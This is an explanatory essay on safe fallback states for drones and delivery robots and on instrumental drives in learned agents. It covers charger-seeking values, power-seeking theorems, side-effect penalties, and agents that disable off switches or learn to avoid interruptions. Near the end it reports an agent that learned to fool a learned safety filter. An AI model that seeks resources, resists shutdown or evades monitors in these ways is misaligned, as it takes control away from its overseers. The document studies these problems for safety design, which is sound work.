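Hovering would keep a drone safe only until its battery ran out, and landing at once could put it in a lake or on a road. Flying home also takes energy. Suppose a drone is 2 km away, has an airspeed of 12 m/s and has 300 s of battery left. Without wind, it gets home in 167 s. Against a headwind of 7 m/s, it moves at only 5 m/s over the ground and needs 400 s, so it comes down 500 m short. The designer therefore has to give the drone other landing places, or make it turn back while it still has enough energy for the expected wind.

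The home point may no longer be safe either. A drone that took off from a boat could return to open water. The route back can also run into a building taller than the preset height, or pass through airspace where a helicopter is working.

The fallback can also fail altogether. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield and landed, but a software fault prevented this. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators restored the link and brought it back. They could not override the mistake while the link was down, which is when a return-home function has to work.

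| Fallback | What it protects | Who may bear the cost | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi stops and waits | Passengers and people nearby, from a crash | Other road users and emergency crews | Remote assistants, or first responders with a manual override |
| Spacecraft enters safe mode | The spacecraft and its mission | Scientists who lose observations | Ground controllers, after a signal delay |
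| Drone returns home | The drone, and people below if the route is clear | People and aircraft along the route | The pilot, once the link works again |

A delivery robot moves among strangers who don't benefit from its staying intact. Protecting its battery and parcel should therefore matter much less than protecting them. A default that keeps the robot running even when that is worse for them would need strict limits.

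### A procedure for choosing a safe state

A designer can choose the state for each place in seven steps:

1. Divide the area where the machine works into kinds of place, such as pavement, crossing and lift doorway.
2. For each kind of place, estimate how much harm the machine would do by standing there for ten seconds, ten minutes and an hour. Include people who might need the space in an emergency.
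3. List the better places within reach, and check that the machine can get to them without its planner.
4. Specify when the machine must not move, for example after it has touched a person.
5. Repeat the estimates for the whole fleet, assuming that one fault stops every machine at the busiest time of day.
6. Decide who can move or restart the machine, how quickly they have to respond, and what happens if they don't. Their means of control should still work after the fault that stopped the machine.
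7. If a place has no acceptable state within reach, let the machine enter only when it already has a safe way through and enough time to use it.

The last step applies part of the fallback earlier. If a robot has no safe way across a road, it waits at the kerb, so it never has to choose between two bad options in the road.

### The delivery robot on a pavement

If a robot's planner fails while the robot is on a pavement, the robot first brakes along a path it has already checked. It can then wait briefly in case the planner recovers. If the planner hasn't recovered within, say, 30 seconds, a simple controller moves the robot slowly to the edge of the pavement, as long as its sensors show a clear path.

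The designer should mark some parts of the edge as unsuitable beforehand, including fire exits, bus stops and the lowered kerbs that wheelchair users need. To prevent several robots from gathering in one spot, each should keep a minimum distance from any robot that has already stopped. It can do this with its own sensors, so the rule still works if the network caused the failure.

At the edge, the robot could probably wait an hour without doing much harm. It should still call an operator at once, because the operator may have other robots to deal with first.

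### The delivery robot on a crossing

If the robot stops on a crossing, it can't stay there for long. Suppose the road is 8 m wide and the robot is 0.8 m long, so it has to travel 8.8 m from entering the road to being completely clear of it. At its normal speed of 1.5 m/s, this takes 5.9 s, but the simple controller drives at only 0.5 m/s.

If the planner fails just as the robot enters, and the simple controller always continues to the far side, the crossing takes 17.6 s. Heading for the nearer kerb instead reduces the worst case to 11.7 s. This occurs when the planner fails halfway, after 4.4 m, because the robot has taken 2.9 s to get there and needs another 8.8 s to reach either kerb.

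The robot should therefore enter only if pedestrians have right of way for at least another 11.7 s, plus a margin for detecting the failure and stopping before it reverses. It also needs sensors that cover the ground behind it, and free space at both kerbs. If a group of people is waiting on the near side, the robot may have nowhere to back into.

If someone blocks the way, the simple controller stops and tries the other direction. If both are blocked, the robot stays still, turns on its warning lights and calls for help. It also lets people move it by hand. For example, pulling a handle could release the wheel brakes, and letting go would lock them again so that the robot can't roll away on a slope. After a collision, the robot follows the same rule but does not try to move by itself.

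### The delivery robot in a lift doorway

A robot that stops in a lift doorway is unlikely to be hit by anything moving faster than the door, but it can prevent everyone in the building from using the lift. This may be only a brief nuisance, but it could be an emergency if someone upstairs needs a stretcher.

The robot should end up in the lobby. If it was entering the lift when the planner failed, it reverses, and if it was leaving, it continues forwards. It then moves away from the door and stops against a wall. Continuing into the lift would also clear the doorway, but the robot would take up space in the lift and might travel to another floor, where the operator would have to find it.

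Before it enters the doorway, the robot should check that there is room for it inside and that the space behind it is likely to stay clear. If people follow it so closely that it can't reverse, it stops and announces that it needs room. Building staff should be able to push it out without calling the operator, since the phone line may be busy with calls about other robots.

A building-wide network fault could interrupt five robots on the same floor. If all of them head for the same wall, they may block the corridor to the stairs. The designer can assign each robot a different waiting place in advance and limit the number of robots on each floor to the number of waiting places there.

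## Finding instrumental drives in learned fallbacks

A learned fallback is harder to predict than a programmed one. If the designer programs the delivery robot to stop at the edge of the pavement, they know where it will end up. But if the robot takes whichever action has the highest cached value, it may head for its charger when the planner is late. The designer then has to find out whether it does this only when the battery is low or at any battery level.

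### Why learned values include the charger

If an agent acts well, the value of a state is the reward it receives there plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because of the second term, a state that gives no reward can have a high value if it leads to states that give large rewards.

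Suppose the robot earns 10 points per delivery and nothing for charging. Each delivery takes one time step and a fifth of the battery, γ is 0.95, and the robot can charge at most once. With a full battery, it can make five deliveries, worth 10 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴) = 45 points. With a fifth of the battery left and no charger nearby, it can make only one, worth 10 points. If it is at the charger with a fifth left, it can charge for one step and then make five deliveries, worth 0.95 × 45 = 43 points. Being at the charger is therefore worth 33 points more than being away from it, even though charging earns no points.

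The same happens with open options. If each job pays 0 or 10 points with equal probability, a place where the robot can reach only one job is worth 5 points, while a place where it can choose the better of two is worth 7.5.

Staying switched on usually has value too, but this depends on the rewards. If the agent loses one point at every further step and has nothing left to earn, then with a discount factor of 0.95, staying on forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20 points, so switching off is better.

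These values are correct, but a value function's estimates can be wrong if its inputs leave out relevant information. If the inputs include the battery level and the current job, it can learn that the charger is worth little before a short trip with a full battery. Without them, it can only learn an average over all the trips in its training, so it will assign the charger a high value even when the robot doesn't need it.

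### How much reward a wrong value can cost

Suppose every cached value is within ε of the true one. The robot searches h steps ahead with a correct model, adds up the discounted rewards along each path, and adds the cached value of the last state, multiplied by γ^h. It then takes the first step of the best path and searches again. Compared with an agent that always chooses perfectly, it loses at most

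2γ^h ε / (1 − γ).

The derivation has three steps:

1. The cached value at the end of a path is wrong by at most ε, and the search multiplies it by γ^h. The estimate for each action is therefore wrong by at most γ^h ε.
2. The search may overrate one action by this amount and underrate another by the same amount, so the action it picks can be up to 2γ^h ε worse than the best.
3. The robot may make such a mistake at every step. The discounted total is 2γ^h ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), and the sum in brackets equals 1 / (1 − γ).

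*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned values, gives this bound for h = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the factor γ^h for longer searches to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas.

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the bound falls as the search gets longer:

| Steps of lookahead (h) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 23.9 |
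| 20 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 3.1 |

The first few rows are less informative than they look. If the robot earns between 0 and 1 point per step, it can earn at most 20 points in total, so it cannot lose 38. The bound falls below 20 only at h = 14.

A robot that carries out several steps before it searches again consults its cached values less often. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound on the return lost by an agent that completes all h steps before searching again. With a perfect model and a perfect search, the bound is 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ^h). For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, this is 38 at h = 1 and about 1.1 at h = 20.

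The theorem also covers errors in the model. If the model's predicted probabilities can be off by 1% at each step, the 20-step bound rises from 1.1 to about 8.7, assuming rewards are at most 1 and cached values at most 20. The error would probably be much larger on a busy pavement, where an old plan soon goes out of date.

The bound limits the harm from value errors, but it can't be used to predict drives. The errors might make the robot avoid its charger as easily as seek it. Even if ε is zero, the cached values include all of the charger's usefulness. The bound also covers only the robot's own reward, so it leaves out the harm to a pedestrian whose path the robot blocks while charging.

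Errors change a choice only if they differ between the options. If the robot overrates both the charger and the customer by one point, its choice stays the same. If it overrates the charger by one point and underrates the customer by one, the comparison shifts by two points toward the charger. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) shows that such opposite errors can repeat. In its example, an agent moves along a chain of states, each with a free exit. The agent overestimates the cost beyond the exit and underestimates the cost of going on, so it continues to the end of the chain and incurs a cost of almost 2ε at every state.

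### The charger or the customer

Suppose the delivery robot has cached values of 6 for going to the customer and 8 for going to the charger. Without search, it goes to the charger. If it looks ahead to the end of both trips, it finds that they are really worth 10 and 7, and makes the delivery instead.

The cached value is 4 points too low for the customer and 1 point too high for the charger. Suppose each step of lookahead reduces both errors by 5%. After nine steps, the estimates are 7.48 for the customer and 7.63 for the charger, so the robot still charges. After ten, they are 7.605 and 7.599, so it delivers. Real errors shrink less evenly, but a small change in planning time can still reverse a choice.

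A single trip to the charger doesn't show that the robot has a drive to recharge. For example, the customer may be new, so the robot has never learned how much the delivery is worth. The designer needs to check whether the robot also prefers the charger with other jobs and battery levels.

Errors in the cached values can also make the robot neglect its battery. Suppose the cached values are 8 for the customer and 6 for the charger, but full lookahead gives 5 and 7 because the battery would run out on the way to the customer. The robot then chooses the charger only when it has time to search.

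### Three claims about cached values

The argument that a learned fallback carries instrumental drives combines three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- Cached values include instrumental usefulness.
- A shorter search gives cached values more weight.
- The robot keeps seeking the resource after it has stopped being useful.

That cached values include usefulness follows from what a value function is, as long as the robot has learned it reasonably well.

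A search of h steps multiplies the cached value by γ^h, which is 0.95 for one step and 0.36 for twenty, so a shorter search relies more on the cached value. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AlphaZero plays much better with its search than its trained network does alone, because a long search corrects the network's errors. But a shorter search doesn't necessarily make the robot more likely to charge, because the cached value includes the reward for the delivery as well as the usefulness of the charger, and both gain weight.

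Whether a robot keeps a preference that is no longer useful depends on what it learned and how quickly it can relearn. Mathematics alone is not enough to determine this, so an experiment is needed.

### When the reward itself favours the charger

A robot can also seek its charger because the designer or a learning algorithm has included the charger's usefulness in the reward. More search does not correct this, because the search maximises the wrong reward.

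*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state world to show how bad the result can be. The agent starts in a common state that gives no reward. It can try to leave, but each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an instrumental state, where it loses one point each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

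Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time and the terminal goal is worth 100 points. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the agent 5 points per step in the instrumental state. Under this learned reward, repeating the round earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and loses one point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

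They prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect in their example, if the terminal goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect the problem wherever an agent can collect high rewards only rarely but can stay in a useful state that gives little reward. A charger fits this description, because the robot can stay there all day while customers are far apart.

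A common way of learning rewards from people can cause this mixture of reward and value. Suppose an operator compares short clips of the robot and prefers one in which it arrives at the charger, because a full battery will help later. The standard algorithm assumes that the operator judges only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and there is enough data, the algorithm recovers the value function instead of the reward. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of the two.

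### A test for a drive that outlasts its use

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit.

A designer can test the delivery robot in simulation in a similar way:

1. Train it with a battery that runs down and a working charger, then freeze its value function and reflex policy.
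2. Give it a battery that never runs down and update the model that the search uses, but leave the cached values alone.
3. Place it at the same distance from the charger and a customer, in many different layouts.
4. Run it with search budgets of 0, 8, 32 and 128 simulations, and pause the simulated world during each search so that longer searches don't also cause delays.
5. Count how often it visits the charger before the customer.

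The designer should repeat the test with an ordinary battery. The results can then separate three explanations:

| Explanation | Visits while charging is useful | Visits once charging is useless |
|---|---|---|
| The cached values are out of date | Depend on the trip and the battery level | Frequent without search, rarer with more search |
| The reward itself favours charging | Frequent at every budget | Frequent at every budget |
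| The search works out that the robot needs energy | More frequent with more search | Rare at every budget |

The designer should run the test with two versions of the battery gauge, one that always reads full and one that keeps falling although the robot never runs out of energy. With the full gauge, the reflex policy may ignore the charger because it learned to do so when the battery was full. With the falling gauge, nothing in the policy's input indicates that charging is useless, so visits to the charger show only that the policy lacks this information. Visits despite a full gauge are stronger evidence of a drive.

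The robot might also go to the charger because it often went there in training. To check for this, the designer can add a second place, such as a parcel shelf, that the robot must visit equally often during training but that doesn't affect its battery. In the test, neither place serves a purpose. If the robot visits both equally often, it probably goes to the charger out of habit and not for energy.

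With 200 layouts per budget, a fall in visits from 30% to 10% is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But all those runs use one trained network, and another might learn different values from the same training, so the designer should train several.

### Keys that open nothing

The experiment closest to this test comes from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal that worked in training but fails in a new situation. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

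Extra keys are useless once the agent has one for every chest, so seeking them looks like a preference that persisted after it stopped being useful. But the comparison covered levels with different numbers of keys and chests, not different planning budgets, so it doesn't show whether more search would have sent the agent to the chests.

Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to chop down trees quickly where they were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in new environments. This example is less like the charger case, because harvesting trees was the agent's task and not a means to something else.

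None of these experiments makes a resource useless and then varies the planning time, so none directly tests whether a drive in the cached values persists.

Thorstad doubts that such examples are good evidence about more capable systems. He argues that agents with broad training misgeneralise less, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it rejected the idea as counterproductive. But his argument is less reassuring about fallbacks, because a reflex policy is often a small network with narrow training. A model that can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake might also act differently when it has only a few milliseconds and no chance to reason.

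### Slowing down to think

Computing time is a resource too, and an agent can get more of it by delaying its next decision. *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) describes a planner, Slo'RTS, that sometimes takes a slower action for this reason. A driver does the same when slowing down to read a map before a motorway exit.

Suppose the robot is approaching a fork. The street route takes 30 s. The canal route takes either 20 s or 40 s with equal probability, and the robot could find out which by searching further. If it has to choose now, it expects to take 30 s either way. If it can finish the search first, it will choose the canal if that route takes 20 s and the street otherwise, for an average of (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 s. Slowing down to finish the search is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than five seconds.

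Slo'RTS makes this comparison using bell-shaped distributions instead of two fixed outcomes. For each action, it estimates how much its beliefs about the next choice might change by the time the action ends. Slower actions leave more time to search, so the change can be larger. It then calculates the expected cost of the better option at that point and picks the action with the lowest total.

The researchers first tested the rule in three invented situations:

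- When the planner was already confident about the next choice, it took the fast action.
- When both options were uncertain but so alike that the choice hardly mattered, it also took the fast action.
- When one option was well known and the other might turn out to be much better, it took the slow action.

They also tested Slo'RTS on a grid with a series of irreversible turnings, like motorway exits. It slowed down before the turnings and reached the goal sooner than LSS-LRTA*, which always took the fast actions. These were small problems designed to make slowing down worthwhile. The rule also depends on accurate estimates of how much the search will help.

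An agent using Mo'RTS, an earlier planner, can stay in place and keep planning when the expected benefit outweighs the delay. This requires an action that leaves the world unchanged, which a robot in traffic doesn't have.

These planners calculate the benefit of slowing down for each decision and stop seeking time when it would no longer improve the choice, so slowing down is not a drive in them. A learned policy could acquire the tendency to slow down without making that calculation.

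### Networks that pace before they act

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to plan before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays Sokoban without a separate search program. The network carries information from one step to the next, and they found a plan inside it that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

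At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in cycles. Each step gives it another round of computation, and its plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that training rewards these cycles.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later examined what happens inside such networks during the extra steps. It tested an agent that had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The agent's internal plan improved during the wait in every layer of the network. This helps explain why such agents solve Sokoban levels better when they have time to think before moving.

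Pacing shows that a network can learn to seek a resource that its designer never rewarded directly, even without an explicit search. The reflex policy in a fallback can be such a network. Sokoban's boxes stay where they are while the player paces, but a pavement robot that learned to gain time in a world where nothing else moves might circle in front of a cyclist.

The pacing is useful in Sokoban, so its presence alone doesn't show a drive that has outlasted its purpose. An experimenter can look for such a drive by making the network wait until its plan stops improving, then counting how often it paces. If it paces as much as before, the habit no longer depends on the need for computation.

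### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far, the evidence has come from particular agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what the best policy looks like across many possible rewards. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

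Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

To say what holds for most rewards, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that an action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any starting reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. They prove the following:

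- A state has at least as much power as another for most rewards if its options include a copy of the other's options. This holds for every discount factor.
- An action tends to be optimal if it leads to a set of options that includes a copy of those behind another action. The agent must have no other way to reach either set.
- When only the long-run average reward matters, the best policies tend to end up in larger sets of lasting outcomes. The sets must not share states with each other's alternatives.
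- Under the same long-run measure, they tend not to end up in any one particular state forever. If "off" is a state the agent can never leave, and it could otherwise settle in at least two others, the best policies tend to avoid being switched off.

In the main example, the agent can switch off or enter one of two rooms. It can settle permanently in "off", in one state in the left-hand room, or in either of two states in the right-hand room. The highest reward among these four states is equally likely to fall on any of them, so "off" is the best in only a quarter of the versions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that avoiding "off" is optimal in at least three quarters of the versions.

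The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can observe everything. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. A fallback that acts because the planner ran out of time is likely to be even further from optimal.

Optimal policies don't always take the action that gives more power, either. In one example, one route leads to a junction with access to three end states, and another leads directly to two of them. The junction gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going there is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, a delivery robot might keep more options open by stopping at its charger, but most trips would be better without the detour.

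### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems depend on how the designer counts states. Suppose the designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours entering it. If a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, then the number of states elsewhere is not a good guide either.

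He also objects that an agent maximises its own reward, and the swapped versions don't affect what it does. They would matter if training could easily have produced any of them. But designers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues also point out, so a reward that favours charging over every delivery is less likely than one that favours deliveries.

Another objection is that an agent will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other things. Likewise, the robot may benefit from energy in every job and still not push past people to reach the charger.

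He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but a fallback can cause trouble with a much weaker drive. The objections still affect how a designer should use the theorems, which are a reason to test whether a robot avoids being switched off but don't show how likely this is.

### Does less planning weaken drives?

Instrumental strategies may also come from long deliberation, in which case cutting it short makes the agent safer. Suppose the robot could take a spare battery from another robot's bay. It loses 3 points to delay now and gains 12 points ten steps later through extra deliveries. If its cached values don't account for this later gain, a five-step search counts only the loss of 3 points, so the robot leaves the battery. In a ten-step search, taking the battery is worth −3 + 0.95¹⁰ × 12 = 4.2 points, so the robot takes it.

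Turner and colleagues' work partly supports this view. If γ is zero, the agent maximizes only its next reward. If rewards also follow the same distribution in every state, the agent in their example no longer favors the room with more options and is equally likely to choose either room.

However, a short search is not the same as a low discount factor. A robot that looks one step ahead and adds a cached value still accounts for later rewards, because the cached value includes them. A short search without cached values is closer to the γ = 0 case. It can also miss harm that an action causes later, as in the horizon effect in chess.

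Turner and colleagues also show that planning ability changes which states give an agent power. In one example, the agent chooses between two junctions. The first leads easily to two end states. The second leads to three, but two of those each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. An agent that can reach the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The agent that knows only the easy routes seeks power by going to the first junction, while the best planner goes to the second. Less planning therefore changes what the agent seeks and reduces its power, but it doesn't remove the tendency to seek options.

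A fallback's instrumental drives depend largely on whether the designer shortens the search before or after training. AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the moves its search selects. If a robot's search repeatedly selects taking the spare battery, a network trained this way can learn to take it without searching. Muppidi and colleagues use the planner's own network without search as their reflex policy, so a fallback of that kind could keep a strategy that only a long search could have discovered.

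A designer can check this by training one group of robots with short searches and another with long ones, then testing both without any search:

| Result without search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only robots trained with long searches take the battery | Long searches found the strategy, and the network learned it |
| Robots from both groups take it | The network can learn the strategy without long searches |
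| Neither group takes it, but both do so with a long search | The strategy depends on planning at the time |

Shortening the search at the deadline removes the behaviour only in the last case. In the first two, the robot takes the battery even when the planner returns nothing, so the designer has to change the training or the fallback.

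## Writing defaults that do not seek resources or resist shutdown

If training has given a fallback a drive, the designer can penalise that drive during training or replace the fallback with one that follows written rules. A penalty needs a reference point because the robot's gain from an action is measured against what would have happened otherwise. Researchers usually use a default action, such as the no-op, as the reference.

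### What to compare an action with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state of the world when the agent began.
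- **Inaction:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

In one of their tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting-state baseline, the person eating the sushi counts as a change to the world. Under two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent this, which they call interference.

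In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every later step that the vase stays intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, a behavior called offsetting. A delivery robot trained this way might hand over a parcel and then take it back. Stepwise inaction avoids this problem because it penalizes the agent for the rescue only once, at the step that earns the reward.

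However, stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too. The fix is to predict what would happen if the agent acted and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. This comparison reveals the delayed effect because the vase breaks only in the first prediction.

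### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest return the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the sum of the changes relative to the no-op:

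penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, no-op),

where R is the reward for its actual job and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot has three auxiliary goals and can wait, go to its charger, or drive down a ramp that it can't climb back up.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after waiting | After going to the charger | After taking the ramp |
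|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the library | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Reach the hospital | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Patrol the pavement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The values after waiting add up to 20, so the scaled penalty is 7/20 = 0.35 for the charger and 5/20 = 0.25 for the ramp. With λ = 0.67, the paper's default, going to the charger lowers the robot's score by 0.23 points. The robot should go only if charging adds more than that to its score for the actual job.

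AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

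The designer has to choose λ carefully. In the paper's tests, reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The agent then receives 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 it never finishes its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system operates, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### An off switch the agent could disable later

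AUP with a one-step comparison can fail to stop an agent from disabling its off switch. In one test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch first. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives the agent one point for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points, so disabling the switch should carry a penalty of about 250.

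But an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so it loses almost none of that value by waiting. Turner and colleagues give the resulting penalty as 1. Under their definition of the reward, it should be 0, because the agent is on at every step in both cases.

Their repair is to look nine steps ahead, assuming that the agent does nothing after its first action. The agent is then still on in one prediction and off in the other. They tested this version and several others in five small grid worlds:

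| Version of AUP | Failures in the five tests |
|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with lookahead | None |
| Stepwise baseline without lookahead | Disabled the off switch |
| Penalty on losses only | Disabled the off switch |
| Inaction baseline | Put the vase back on the belt |
| Starting-state baseline | Disabled the off switch and interfered with a moving pallet |

Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. They tried penalty weights of up to 300 and kept the best, which may explain why their result differs from Turner and colleagues' result. Turner and colleagues' version also left the switch alone once its penalty weight, λ, was above 1.

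The version that passed every test needs a perfect model and time to look ahead, so a planner that has run out of time can't use it. The version without lookahead could run as a reflex policy, but it disabled the switch. A designer could compute the lookahead penalties during training, when the simulator can pause, and then test whether the trained reflex policy leaves the switch alone.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

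A no-op is a poor baseline for a moving car. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing, so almost any lesser harm looks acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but say that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

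AUP can even penalize the agent for preventing the crash. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a suitcase, and a no-op keeps it moving at its last speed. Its auxiliary values would total 2 after the collision and 20 after braking. If every value is higher after braking, the scaled penalty for braking is 18/2 = 9.

If the designer instead uses a checked stop as the baseline, braking has no penalty and hitting the suitcase has a penalty of 18/20 = 0.9. The formula doesn't have to change, because *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* states AUP for any chosen baseline action.

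The choice of baseline also determines which resources the robot can acquire without a penalty. If the baseline were returning to the charger, the robot could charge without a penalty and would receive one for staying away.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions even if it isn't penalised for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for an outside box to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to favour the boxes outside.

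"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change of policy. The agent follows an interruption policy, such as stopping, and then returns to its own policy. It is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it updates its action values. After each step, Q-learning moves the value of the action towards

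reward + γ × the value of the best next action.

Sarsa instead uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes, which may be the interruption.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between a busy square and a quiet street. In the square, its best next action is worth 10 points, but half the time an operator makes it stop, which is worth 4. In the street, its best next action is worth 8 points and nobody interrupts it. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, the learned values are:

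| Algorithm | Busy square | Quiet street | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 | Square |
| Sarsa | 0.95 × (10 + 4) / 2 = 6.65 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 | Street |

Sarsa has learned to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe-Sarsa, updates its values using a next action sampled from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption has replaced that action. In the long run it learns the same values as Q-learning.

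The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, bounded rewards and suitable learning rates. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, though their probability can slowly approach 1. If a fallback always took over in the square, the robot would never learn the value of its own actions there.

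Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, so being very capable does not necessarily make a learner resist interruption.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions. They find that the response depends on what the algorithm optimises:

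| What the algorithm optimises | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward received | Evolution strategies | Can avoid situations with overrides, and actions that trigger them |
| Value based on the next action actually taken | Sarsa | Can avoid situations with overrides |
| Value based on the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores overrides |
| Value based on an action from its own policy | Safe-Sarsa | Ignores overrides |

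### Timeouts as interruptions

When an agent misses a deadline, the fallback also replaces its action. If the fallback lowers reward during training, an agent that learns the way Sarsa does could learn to avoid being cut short. This is an inference from work on overrides in general, and it needs a test on planners that time out.

An agent can avoid timeouts in harmless ways, such as slowing down before a busy junction, but it would be a problem if the agent lengthened its own deadline or took processor time from the monitor. A study by William Saunders and colleagues gives examples of both kinds of behaviour. A person cancelled an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent received a penalty for each one. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent learned to avoid such actions. But Langlois and Everitt note that an agent in that work also learned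 to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

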